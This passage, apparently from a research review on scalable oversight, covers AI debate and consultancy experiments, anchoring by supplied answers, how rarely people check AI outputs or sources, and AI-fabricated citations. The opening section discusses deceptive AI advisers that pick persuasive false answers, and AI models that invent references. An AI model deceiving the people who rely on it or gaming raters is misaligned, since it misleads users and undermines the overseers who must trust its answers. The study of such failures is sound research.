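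Khan and colleagues' own figures partly support the objection. The best AI judge answered 92.5% of the questions correctly when it could read the story. An equally capable adviser that simply gave its answer would presumably be right about as often, so people who accepted its answers without checking them would have scored higher than the 88% that human judges reached by reading debates.

The argument for the even split is that it represents a worst case. Michael and colleagues chose it to imitate a failure of AI training in which raters can't tell true outputs from false ones and the AI learns only to sound truthful. If an AI might be lying, its record on other questions is a poor reason to accept its answer to this one. An even split also gives debate and consultancy the same starting odds.

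*Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) argues that letting an AI adviser choose its side can be safe even if the adviser is inclined to deceive. Roger proposes training the adviser to be as convincing as possible, letting it pick which answer to defend, and adopting whatever it picks. If true answers are easier to defend than false ones, an adviser trying to be convincing will choose the true one.

A simplified model that Roger uses shows how much this could matter. Suppose the convincingness of an argument varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of 0.1 for right answers and −0.1 for wrong ones. A judge who hears one argument and accepts it if its convincingness is above zero is right about 54% of the time. A judge who hears both and picks the more convincing one is right about 56% of the time. But an adviser who knows the right answer and can't predict the random part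 does best by defending the right answer every time, so anyone who adopts the answer it defends is always right.

The model depends on arguments for true answers being more convincing than arguments for false ones. In a comment on the proposal, Akbir Khan, first author on the 2024 debate study, doubts that this holds when a non-expert hears a single adviser. Such a judge might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational. The judge can spot the false argument only by comparing the two, which debate makes possible. Roger accepts that if both sides are equally convincing, a deceptive adviser can make open consultancy wrong every time, whereas with an assigned adviser the judge would be right half the time. He replies that in such a case one should toss a coin instead of consulting an AI. This advice is of little help to laypeople,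 because they usually can't tell which questions are like this.

Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Recchia and colleagues trained their open consultants to persuade, so their results don't test Roger's prediction. Another commenter raised the practical problem that judges may stop paying attention once an adviser is usually right. If researchers respond by concentrating on the cases where it errs, they will push the split between right and wrong advice back towards even.

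Open consultancy is the more realistic comparison for someone deciding whether to rely on an AI's answer. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in a consultancy, and outside experiments nobody instructs the model to be wrong half the time. An even split between right and wrong answers is still the better way to measure *b*.

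### A judge who could search

None of these experiments had a group that answered by searching. The people who scored 60% in Khan and colleagues' study had only the question, so they were in a much weaker position than people with web access. A supplied case that raises accuracy by 18 points over that baseline might add nothing to an hour of research, just as GPT-4's answers added nothing for Recchia and colleagues' freelancers.

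Two studies hint that judges do better with direct access to the evidence. In Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text tasks, every AI judge did best when it read the text itself and answered without an adviser. Michael and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling for their questions at about 92.5%, compared with 84% for judges of human debates. But in both comparisons, readers with direct access are given the one document that contains the answer, in language they understand. A layperson with a question about surgery has to find the document first and may not understand it.

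Search could also change how people reach wrong answers. Most misled judges were missing a passage that the adviser had kept back. With a search engine, the adviser would no longer control what they could read, but they would still need to know what to look for. The freelancers with GPT-4's answers grew more confident in wrong ones after searching. A cheap, direct test would be to give a random half of the judges in a consultancy a search box for the hidden story, and to add a third group with the search box and no adviser.

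## How a supplied answer anchors the person checking it

Anchoring occurs when the first answer a person sees biases their later search and judgment toward it. It may explain why the freelancers who checked GPT-4's answers became more confident in the wrong ones as they searched. Several processes can cause anchoring, and a remedy for one may not affect another.

### Three processes with the same result

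Suppose a layperson reads that the tool dealer was free to withdraw the offer, searches for twenty minutes and still concludes that there is no contract. They may have started from the supplied answer and adjusted too little, so the search raised some doubts but not enough to change their conclusion. They may have searched for support, such as by looking up whether an unpaid promise is binding, and found only the ordinary rule. Or they may have deferred to the source because it probably knows more contract law than they do.

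Deferring to a supplied answer works better than checking it when the source is usually right and the person can't tell good answers from bad ones. But adjusting too little from that answer and searching for support for it are faults in handling evidence, and they can mislead even someone determined to judge the answer on its merits.

The final verdict looks the same in all three cases, but changing the conditions of an experiment can separate them.

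| Change to the experiment | Adjusting too little | Searching for support | Deferring to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| People know that the answer was picked at random | Pull remains | Pull may remain | Pull disappears |
| People cannot search | Pull remains | Pull disappears | Pull remains |
| People see the answer only after finishing their own research | Pull disappears | Pull disappears | Pull remains |

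People may still search for support after the first change, because they often test an idea by looking for cases that fit it, even if they have no reason to believe it. The last row is also simplified. The source's expertise is the same before and after the person's research, but people may trust themselves more once they have finished their research.

### A pull from a random number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) reports the classic demonstration of anchoring. Experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of people to get a number between 0 and 100. People then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in a group whose number was 10, and 45 in a group whose number was 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

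Nobody could have thought the wheel's number was based on knowledge of the United Nations, so deference can't explain the gap. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to people adjusting too little from the number, though people might also have searched their memories for reasons it could be about right.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished work. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. Those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 gave a median estimate of 2,250, while those who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave 512. The correct answer is 40,320. The students had presumably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upwards too little. So people who commit to an answer before seeing someone else's may be anchored by their own answer instead.

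These experiments asked for quick numerical guesses, which people can shift partway towards an anchor. Whether a contract exists is a yes-or-no question, but a supplied answer could still shift a person's confidence. Someone may end up 60% sure of that answer when the evidence they found justifies only 30%. Research ought to weaken an anchor when it turns up a clear answer, because anyone who could look up the number of African countries would not have needed to rely on the wheel.

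### People also give advice too little weight

If people simply clung to whatever answer they were given, advice would be hard to ignore. A large body of research finds that people ignore it too often. In a judge-adviser experiment, a person makes an estimate, sees someone else's and may then revise. Researchers measure the adviser's influence as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

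In an example from Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), someone who first estimates 150, is advised 163 and settles on 155 has moved 5/13 of the way towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.38. They report that the average weight is usually 0.2 to 0.3. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, call this tendency to give advice little weight egocentric discounting. The review *Social information use* counted 45 studies in which people clearly gave too little weight to information from others, and another four in which this was less clear.

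How much accuracy people lose by discounting advice depends on how good the adviser is. If both people are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight to give the adviser's answer is 0.5, which halves the variance of the error. A weight of 0.3 still reduces it by 42%, so discounting does little harm. But if the adviser's typical error is half the size of the person's own, the best weight is 0.8, which reduces the variance by 80%. A weight of 0.3 reduces it by only 49%, so by this measure a novice loses a lot of accuracy by discounting an expert's answer.

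The average can also hide large differences in how people respond to advice. Himmelstein and Budescu model each revision as a choice between declining the advice, adopting it and compromising. An average weight of 0.3 could mean that everyone moved 30% of the way towards the advice, or that three in ten people copied it and the rest ignored it. Someone who copies bad advice is over-relying on it, even if the group on average gives advice too little weight.

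One explanation for discounting advice is that people know the reasons behind their own opinion but not those behind the adviser's. This may also help explain why, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) report, people who already hold an opinion give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them.

In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested how deference to advice depends on its supposed source. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph and then told everyone 163 pounds, one pound less than his actual weight. People gave this advice a weight of 0.30 if they thought it came from other people and 0.45 if they thought it came from an algorithm. The number and the timing were identical, so the difference must come from what people believed about the source. Forecasts of song rankings and romantic attraction gave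 similar results. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and the researchers expected, on average, that people would prefer human advice.

People can prefer an algorithm's advice to another person's and still trust it too little. In a further experiment, people learned that the algorithm had averaged the guesses of 314 participants, so they would have done best to abandon their own guess. Instead, they gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. The problem was worse among 70 experienced professionals in US national security, who discounted advice from every source. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than laypeople's.

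People's stated trust in an adviser does not reliably predict how much they will follow the advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) had participants decide on a donation after talking to an AI, another person or nobody. Participants rated the AI advisers as more rational, trustworthy, convincing and sycophantic than the human ones, but donations did not differ between the groups. A donation has no correct amount, so this result is weak evidence about factual questions.

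### Why a layperson may listen too much

The judge-adviser findings count against the idea that people generally over-trust advice, but a layperson with an expert question differs from the people in those experiments. The layperson has usually formed no opinion, gets a rationale as well as an answer, and has good reason to think the source knows more. If people discount advice because they have better access to their own reasons, they should discount it least when they have no reasons of their own and someone else provides some.

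In one part of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, people solved grid puzzles before seeing an AI's answer, and their answer differed from the AI's in 206 trials. In those trials, people with the lowest confidence in their own answer adopted the AI's 82% of the time, compared with 36% for those with the highest confidence. The pattern held after adjusting for whether either answer was right.

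Advice can also lead people to answer when they would otherwise have said they didn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that access to an AI nearly eliminated "I don't know" responses, although its advice was usually wrong. People answered more questions and were right less often. Paying them for accuracy made them consult and follow the AI less, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people with no AI. This is a serious problem for oversight, because a developer who hears "I don't know" knows to find an expert, but may mistake an answer taken from the AI for independent agreement.

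### Seeing the answer first or committing first

If a supplied answer works as an anchor, people should use it better when they reach their own answer first. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this along with other ways of making people think before they accept an AI's suggestion. The 199 crowdworkers looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient three times out of four.

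Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds or pressing a button. The results for picking the ingredient were as follows.

| How people worked | Right on all meals | Right when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% | 64% |
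| Made to think first | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Making people think first recovered a little under half of the accuracy they had lost on the AI's mistakes. But it didn't improve their overall score, because they did slightly worse on meals where the AI was right. The published averages imply they scored about 67% on those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. Both groups with AI would have scored 75% by always accepting the ingredient it suggested, so they followed too many wrong suggestions and rejected too many right ones.

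The three ways of making people think did not differ significantly, so this experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer matters more than waiting half a minute. People rated these designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust and preference ratings were not significantly lower, but people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. On the full task of picking both ingredients, only people who enjoy effortful thinking did significantly better when the AI was wrong. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested a lighter intervention, asking people to reflect on their own confidence, and found no significant change in how they relied on the AI.

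Professionals showed a weaker form of the same effect. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. Eleven saw the AI's results immediately, and eight saw them only after making a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%.

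The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that threshold should look about equally convincing in the X-ray. Yet radiologists who saw the flags immediately were an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to report a finding just above the threshold than just below it. For those who saw the flags later, the estimated difference was 11 points. The flag itself therefore influenced both groups, but it had a much larger effect on radiologists who saw it immediately.

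Overall accuracy was 91% with immediate advice and 90% with delayed advice. Only 7% of the findings were present, so reporting none would have scored 93%. On the findings where experts were expected to agree most, accuracy was higher with immediate advice when the AI was right (96% vs. 94%) and lower when it was wrong (62% vs. 66%). The differences and the study were both small.

As egocentric discounting would predict, the radiologists who committed to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's results revised only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they disagreed with the AI, although the AI was more accurate than they were. Committing first did not measurably slow them down, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But they found the AI's results useful on only 17% of images, compared with 36% for the other group, and rated the tool lower for speeding up their work (2.5 versus 4.2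 on a seven-point scale).

The same pattern appears with opinions about products. According to *First Impressions* (2026), AI summaries swayed people most when they came before user reviews, and often did not change people's opinions when they came afterwards.

### When the AI's answer is usually better

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) found no advantage in having doctors answer before seeing an AI's analysis. In the trial, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up for diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while the other answered using conventional resources and then consulted the AI. Both groups also got a summary of where they and the AI disagreed, with criticisms of each diagnosis.

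Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they saw the AI second and 85% when they saw it first. The overall difference between the two orders was not significant, but doctors who saw the AI first scored significantly higher on final diagnoses and next steps, by 8.9 points. They also took less time per case (631 seconds versus 688), though this difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

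The AI alone did at least as well as the doctors who used it, so its influence usually helped. A trial with such an accurate adviser can't show much about how well doctors resist bad advice. Among the doctors who gave their own answers first, scores for diagnoses and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI but fell in 12.

The trial also showed that an AI can anchor on the person's answer. When doctors answered first and gave the AI their answers, its supposedly independent analysis contained all three of their diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A doctor may mistake this agreement for confirmation. The simplest remedy is to have the AI answer before it sees the doctor's list, and to hide its answer until the doctor has finished.

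### Expertise does not remove the effect

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
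|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Some of the gap presumably exists because correct suggestions helped, so wrong ones probably did less harm compared with working alone than the gap implies. Experience clearly helped the radiologists, but even the most experienced got more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms wrong. In another simulated study, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, wrong AI advice pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their unaided baseline.

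Dratsch and colleagues' radiologists had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, so deference is a natural explanation. Yaniv and Kleinberger found that advisers' reputations form quickly and are easier to lose than to gain. But the review *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* summarises other research on physicians that fits this explanation less well. In that research, the order in which physicians saw correct and incorrect suggestions didn't affect how readily they accepted later ones. If acceptance depended on reputation, a run of bad suggestions should have made them more careful, at least if they noticed the suggestions were bad.

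### Searching with the claim's own words

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) reports five experiments in which encouraging or requiring people to search raised the chance of their rating a false news article as true by 6 to 11 percentage points. In one experiment, people judged a false article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called it false, 17.6% changed their verdict to true, while 5.8% of those who had believed it changed their verdict to false. The effect was concentrated among people whose search results included unreliable sites. About 77% of queries that copied the article's headline or web address returned at least one such site, compared with 21% of other queries.

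One false article warned of an "engineered famine", and searches that included "engineered" found unreliable sites that searches for "famine" alone did not. This is evidence that a claim can steer the search meant to test it, even when the searcher has no wish to believe it. But only about 9% of queries copied a headline or web address, and these made up roughly a quarter of the queries that returned unreliable sites. Searching also does not always backfire. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people found misleading videos less credible after searching.

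### When an answer helps and when it anchors

The best-supported finding is that a supplied answer raises average accuracy when its source is much more accurate than the person, whether the person sees the answer before or after trying the question. Supplied answers raised average accuracy for the crowdworkers and the doctors, but not for the freelancers, whose source was no more accurate than people searching alone.

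There is also good evidence, mostly from short tasks, that a supplied answer has more influence on people who have little confidence in their own. Non-experts often lack that confidence when they face an expert question. The effect may be stronger when the answer is hard to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more when an AI's output is harder to corroborate, but this is a correlation, and people may also defer to save effort.

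There is moderately strong evidence that people accept more wrong answers when they see the supplied answer before committing to their own. Experiments with crowdworkers and radiologists both support this, but the crowdworker experiment can't separate the effect of committing from the effect of waiting, and the radiologist experiment involved only 19 people. Committing first also makes people reject more right answers, so it is better suited to a reviewer whose job is to catch errors than to someone who mainly wants the right answer from a reliable source.

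It is much less clear which process misleads laypeople who research an expert question. An experiment could give two groups the same answer, one before a twenty-minute search and the other after it, and tell half of each group that the answer came from an expert and the other half that it came from another layperson. If the label affected people's final answers, deference would be the likely cause. If the timing did, researchers could use the search records to check whether people who saw the answer first had looked only for support, or had found the contrary evidence and given it too little weight.

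## Whether people check AI answers and what checking costs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers asked or paid people to judge an answer. Outside a study, people can accept an answer without checking it. Whether they check depends partly on how much they trust the answer and partly on how much effort checking takes.

### When checking is worth the time

Let *p* again be the chance that the answer is right. Let *d* be the chance that checking corrects a wrong answer, *L* the loss from acting on a wrong answer, and *c* the cost of checking. Checking pays when

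(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

With *p* = 0.9, *d* = 0.4 and *L* = $100, checking saves $4 on average. Twenty minutes of checking at $15 an hour costs $5, so the person would do better to accept the answer without checking it. Checking would pay if it took less than 16 minutes, or if a mistake cost more than $125.

This rule leaves out right answers that people wrongly reject. If checking leads someone to reject 5% of right answers, and each of those mistakes also costs $100, the average loss is 0.9 × 0.05 × $100 = $4.50, which is more than the $4 gain even before counting the person's time. The freelancers who researched GPT-4's answers were in roughly this position, since they were no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer.

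Checking any one answer saves less as AI improves. At *p* = 0.98, the same check saves 80 cents, which is worth about three minutes. People who check less as a result may still act on fewer wrong answers. Someone who checks everything at *p* = 0.9 acts on wrong answers 6% of the time, while someone who checks nothing at *p* = 0.98 does so 2% of the time. But if a mistake would cost $100,000, the check at *p* = 0.98 would save $800 on average and be well worth doing.

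People have to guess *p* and *d*. A layperson who has never heard of the exception for merchants may think a five-minute search is enough to test the answer about the tool dealer's offer, and so overestimate *d*. The loss from a wrong answer may also fall on someone else. An employee who passes a wrong answer on to a client may have little to lose personally, and will then check less than the client would want.

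People can also check only the answers that seem doubtful. If something about an answer lowers its chance of being right from 90% to 60%, the expected saving in the first example rises from $4 to $16. Selective checking can therefore catch many errors with few checks, provided that the signs people look for do accompany errors.

### Cheaper checking in a maze

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether people respond to the effort and benefits of checking. Across five experiments, 731 participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall. Over-reliance was the share of wrong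 suggestions that people accepted.

On mazes of 10 by 10 and 25 by 25 squares, the highlighted route made no clear difference to how many wrong suggestions people accepted. On mazes of 50 by 50, people who saw it accepted fewer. Vasconcelos and colleagues attribute this to effort, since following the route takes about as much work as solving a small maze but much less than solving a large one.

The researchers also gave some people the same route in words ("left, up, right" and so on). These people accepted more wrong suggestions than those who saw the highlighted line, and about as many as those who saw no explanation. Both versions contained the same information, so the difference is probably due to the effort of tracing written directions through a maze.

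In a small follow-up, the line turned blue wherever it continued past a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. In another experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each correct maze, and they accepted fewer wrong suggestions when the bonus was larger. In a final experiment, people thought the explanations were worth more money when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to follow.

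Together, these results are good evidence that people over-rely on AI answers partly because they decide checking isn't worth the effort. They also suggest why explanations often fail to reduce over-reliance. People have little reason to read an explanation critically if that takes as much work as answering the question themselves.

Mazes are a favourable case, however, because anyone who follows a highlighted route can see whether it crosses a wall, so *d* is close to 1. The wrong rationale about the tool dealer's offer has no such visible fault. The blue line also required software that already had the mistake's location, and an AI with that information about its own answer could correct it.

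The difference in *d* may also explain why bonuses helped the freelancers and fact-checkers in earlier sections less. Paying people more makes them try harder, but extra effort helps little if they can't recognise the mistake.

### How often people open the sources

Opening a cited source is among the easiest ways to check an AI's answer, but people rarely do it. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analysed the browsing records of 900 American adults for March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, of which 12,593 produced an AI summary. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in 1% of visits to those pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when there was a summary, compared with 15% when there wasn't. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a page with a summary (26%) than one without (16%).

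The summaries may not have caused all of these differences, because Google showed them more often for long searches and for questions, and people may click less after such searches anyway. The records also don't show whether anyone read the summary. In a February 2026 survey reported in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries*, 60% of American adults said they ever read them.

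Someone who doesn't click also isn't necessarily careless. If the question is when a shop closes, the summary is probably right, and *L* is a wasted trip. The 1% figure covers every kind of search, so it doesn't show how often people check answers that matter.

*Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026) reports a smaller study in which 12 undergraduates asked nine AI chat systems questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and judged the accuracy of the answers. Judging accuracy gave them a direct reason to open the sources, though the researchers said nothing about references. Mouse recordings showed that, for every system, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students often agreed with an answer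 without looking at any reference, and they rated most of the systems above 4 out of 5 for satisfaction.

The students may have been more diligent than the 12% click rate suggests. In the researchers' own tests, ChatGPT gave an average of 9.5 references per answer. If students saw about as many, a 12% click rate would be roughly one click per answer, which could be a reasonable spot check. DeepSeek gave only 2.1 references per answer, so a similar click rate would mean that most answers went unchecked. The study had only 12 students, with little at stake, so it provides little evidence about careful users.

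Opening a source helps only if the source bears on the claim. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) had people examine the citations of four AI search engines. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. These systems date from early 2023, so the percentages are out of date. A more lasting concern is that answers that seemed more helpful tended to have less accurate citations. A reader who opens sources only when an answer looks poor would therefore miss many of the bad citations.

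### Questioning the AI in the conversation

A person can ask the AI where a claim comes from, or tell it that it's wrong, instead of opening a source. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, studied 489,283 AI answers and the user messages that followed them. The conversations came from a collection of publicly shared chats and a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users had agreed to contribute. An AI model sorted the users' replies. "Where does it say that?" would count as checking, and "The notice says Monday" as challenging. If the user continued the conversation without doing either, that counted as accepting.

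Among replies that engaged with a checkable claim or recommendation, 28.7% checked or challenged it. That is about 22% of all replies in the study.

Biswas and Lin also found that when an answer expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking replies to accepting ones was about 10% higher. When an answer partially refused the request, that ratio was 83% higher, and the ratio of challenging to accepting replies was 109% higher. Both ratios were a little under 25% higher when the answer advised the user to verify something. Answers with links also had more checking and challenging replies, but only 1.3% of the answers contained a written-out web address. Biswas and Lin detected appeals to research, experts or another authority in about 32% of the answers, although a small audit suggests that a third of those detections were mistaken.

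These associations don't show that any wording makes people check. Someone who is already sceptical may ask for sources and therefore get links. An answer's features also predicted the next reply poorly, scoring 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The topic, the type of request and the position in the conversation predicted it slightly better, at 0.59.

The user and the topic seem to have mattered more than the wording. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users checked or challenged the AI at least 71% of the time. Technical help was overrepresented in these conversations, and writing was underrepresented. One plausible reason is that users find out at once that technical advice was wrong if their program crashes, but usually get no such signal when a legal or medical answer is wrong.

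The 28.7% figure is hard to convert into a general rate of checking. The study excludes answers that received no reply, and so everyone who read an answer and left. It also doesn't record clicks or searches elsewhere, so some people who seemed to accept an answer may have looked it up first. Asking an AI "Are you sure?" takes almost no effort, but the reply comes from the system that may have made the mistake, so both *c* and *d* in the rule may be low.

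### Hard medical questions with search a click away

People check AI answers much more when the question is hard and the tools for checking are readily available. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 participants each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared AI answers, half of which were wrong. Nearly all participants had a degree, but none worked in medicine. They could open links in the AI's answer or use a Google search panel in the same window.

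The researchers divided the participants into four equal groups. One saw no indication of the AI's uncertainty. Another saw a single uncertainty score for the whole answer, a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning, and the fourth saw the uncertain words highlighted in red.

People who saw no uncertainty display opened a link on 55.7% of questions and searched on 34.2%. For those who saw the diagram of reasoning steps, the rates were lower, at 31.8% and 24.7%. The other two displays did not significantly reduce either rate. The size of the drop in link clicks is doubtful because another part of the paper gives much lower click rates for the diagram group, between 12% and 20%.

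The diagram seems to have replaced outside checking for some people. One participant said they did not verify because the AI had already summarised "all key information". Of the 21 people who saw an uncertainty display and did not verify, 12 had the diagram. But people with the diagram also searched more when the AI was wrong, so they checked less but targeted their checks better.

Highlighting uncertain words, by contrast, left checking about the same but raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%, even though a warning should lower it. Some participants found the highlights a useful guide to what needed checking, while others called them visual noise.

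None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group. People with the diagram searched on about a quarter fewer questions than people with no display, and their accuracy was only one percentage point lower. The searches they skipped would probably have corrected few errors, which would make *d* small for these questions.

The high checking rates depend on the setting. The participants had agreed to spend time on medical questions, and the search panel was always visible. After each question they also had to say what they had based their answer on, which alone may have reminded them to check. People using a chatbot at home get no such reminder, though they may have more at stake if the question is about their own health.

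### Why surveys give higher figures

Surveys that ask people whether they check give more reassuring results. *Alignment Debt* (Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys, 2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, mostly young and well educated, and 84.6% said they cross-checked AI answers. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland. Of those who used AI chatbots, 38% said they always verified the information, 51% selectively and 11% never.

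| Source | What it counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Visits to a page with an AI summary in which the person clicked a cited source | 1% |
| Ouyang and Narechania | ChatGPT references that students clicked | about 12% |
| Biswas and Lin | Relevant replies that checked or challenged the AI | 28.7% |
| *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* | Medical questions on which people opened a link (no uncertainty display) | 55.7% |
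| Ryser and colleagues | Users who say they always verify | 38% |
| Oyemike and colleagues | Users who say they cross-check with an outside source | 84.6% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the survey in Kenya and Nigeria counted people, while browsing records track visits. The survey classed anyone who named at least one outside source, usually Google, as someone who cross-checks. If a person reads 100 AI summaries and has a 1% chance of opening a source each time, the chance that they open at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. At 5%, it is over 99%, so nearly everyone could truthfully say they check AI answers while leaving 95% of them unchecked.

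Browsing and chat records also miss some checking. Someone may compare an answer with what they already know, ask a colleague or open a website they trust. Pew Research Center looked only at the next page a person visited, so it counted a second Google search to confirm a summary as further searching.

These two reasons can't account for the 38% who say they *always* verify, because that is a claim about every answer. Some of them were evidently wrong about themselves, since Ryser and colleagues found participants who said both that they verified everything and that they relied on AI summaries without question. People know they ought to check, which probably inflates the figure. The survey also showed participants an example of an AI error, which may have made some of them more cautious in their answers.

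The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Ryser and colleagues cite a global survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and one by the consultancy EY in which fewer than a third of users, and 27% in Germany, regularly checked. Asking people whether they rely on unchecked output encourages them to admit a lapse, whereas people asked how they verify it are encouraged to describe a good habit.

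The best test of self-reported searching would compare what people say they did with records of what the same people did. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* collected both, but its published figures allow only a rough comparison. People who saw a single uncertainty score said they had used their own internet search for about 45% of their answers. Software recorded searches on 34% of questions for people who saw no uncertainty display, and the recorded rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. Some of the gap may come from people overstating how often they searched, and some from unrecorded searches in another browser window.

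Surveys are more useful for finding out when people check. A quarter of Ryser and colleagues' participants said that whether they checked depended on the consequences of a mistake. "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%," one wrote, but the same person liked to verify information for a university essay. In Kenya and Nigeria, people who complained about wrong or unsourced answers were more likely than others to say that they cross-checked (91.5% against 80.8%). People who complained about slow or weak connections were slightly less likely to say so (80.7% against 87.2%). The second difference could be chance, but we would expect it if a poor connection makes checking harder.

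Several of Ryser and colleagues' participants also said they checked answers that seemed strange or illogical. This works in subjects they know something about. But on an expert question, a fluent wrong answer may seem no stranger to a layperson than a right one, so they may not check it.

### Fabricated citations

Even professionals skip checks that would take a minute. In 2023 a federal court in New York sanctioned lawyers who had submitted legal authorities that an AI system had invented (*Mata v. Avianca*, described by Biswas and Lin). Looking up a legal authority is routine for a lawyer, and the loss from citing a fictitious one can be severe, so by the cost rule these lawyers should have checked. They most likely didn't because they badly overestimated *p*.

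Researchers make the same mistake. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used software to look up 2.2 million citations from 56,381 papers on AI and computer security. The software flagged 2,530 citations whose titles it couldn't match to a known work. The team checked each of these by hand and concluded that 739 were invalid, affecting 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. The share of papers with an invalid citation averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. People evidently produced some invalid citations without AI, but AI is a plausible cause of the increase. When the team asked 13 AI models for references, the models invented between 14% and 95% of them.

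In a survey with 94 usable responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. The reviewers' choice seems easier to justify, because only about one citation in 3,000 was invalid. If a check takes a minute and the reviewer's time is worth $15 an hour, checking a random citation is worth the cost only if an invalid one does at least $750 of harm. For an author who took references from an AI model that invents 14% of them, the threshold is about $1.80. The author can also check much more efficiently than the reviewer, who doesn't know where the references came from.

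Proving that a citation is fake can take far longer than confirming a real one. Sixteen people needed about a month to go through the 2,530 flagged citations, or roughly an hour per citation if they worked full time. A checker can confirm a real paper as soon as they find it, but a failed search might only mean that they looked in the wrong place. Authors can avoid most of this work by leaving out any reference they can't find.

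Software can also make checking worthwhile for reviewers. In this study, about 29% of the citations that people had to examine after the software's check were invalid, compared with about 0.03% without it. About 70% of the survey's respondents strongly supported such automated checks. But the software compared only titles, so it would pass a citation to a real paper that doesn't support the author's claim. Finding that mistake still requires someone to read and understand the paper.

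## Comparisons in place of demonstrations in AI training

AI developers also pay people to check answers, and use their judgments to train the models that wrote the answers. A developer can ask someone to write an answer for an AI to imitate (a demonstration) or to choose the better of two AI outputs (a preference comparison). When the question is outside that person's field, writing a demonstration amounts to answering unaided, while comparing outputs is an unusual form of checking because both outputs may be wrong.

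Between 2017 and 2023, developers came to rely heavily on comparisons, partly because they assumed that rating answers is easier than writing them.

### Why developers turned to comparisons

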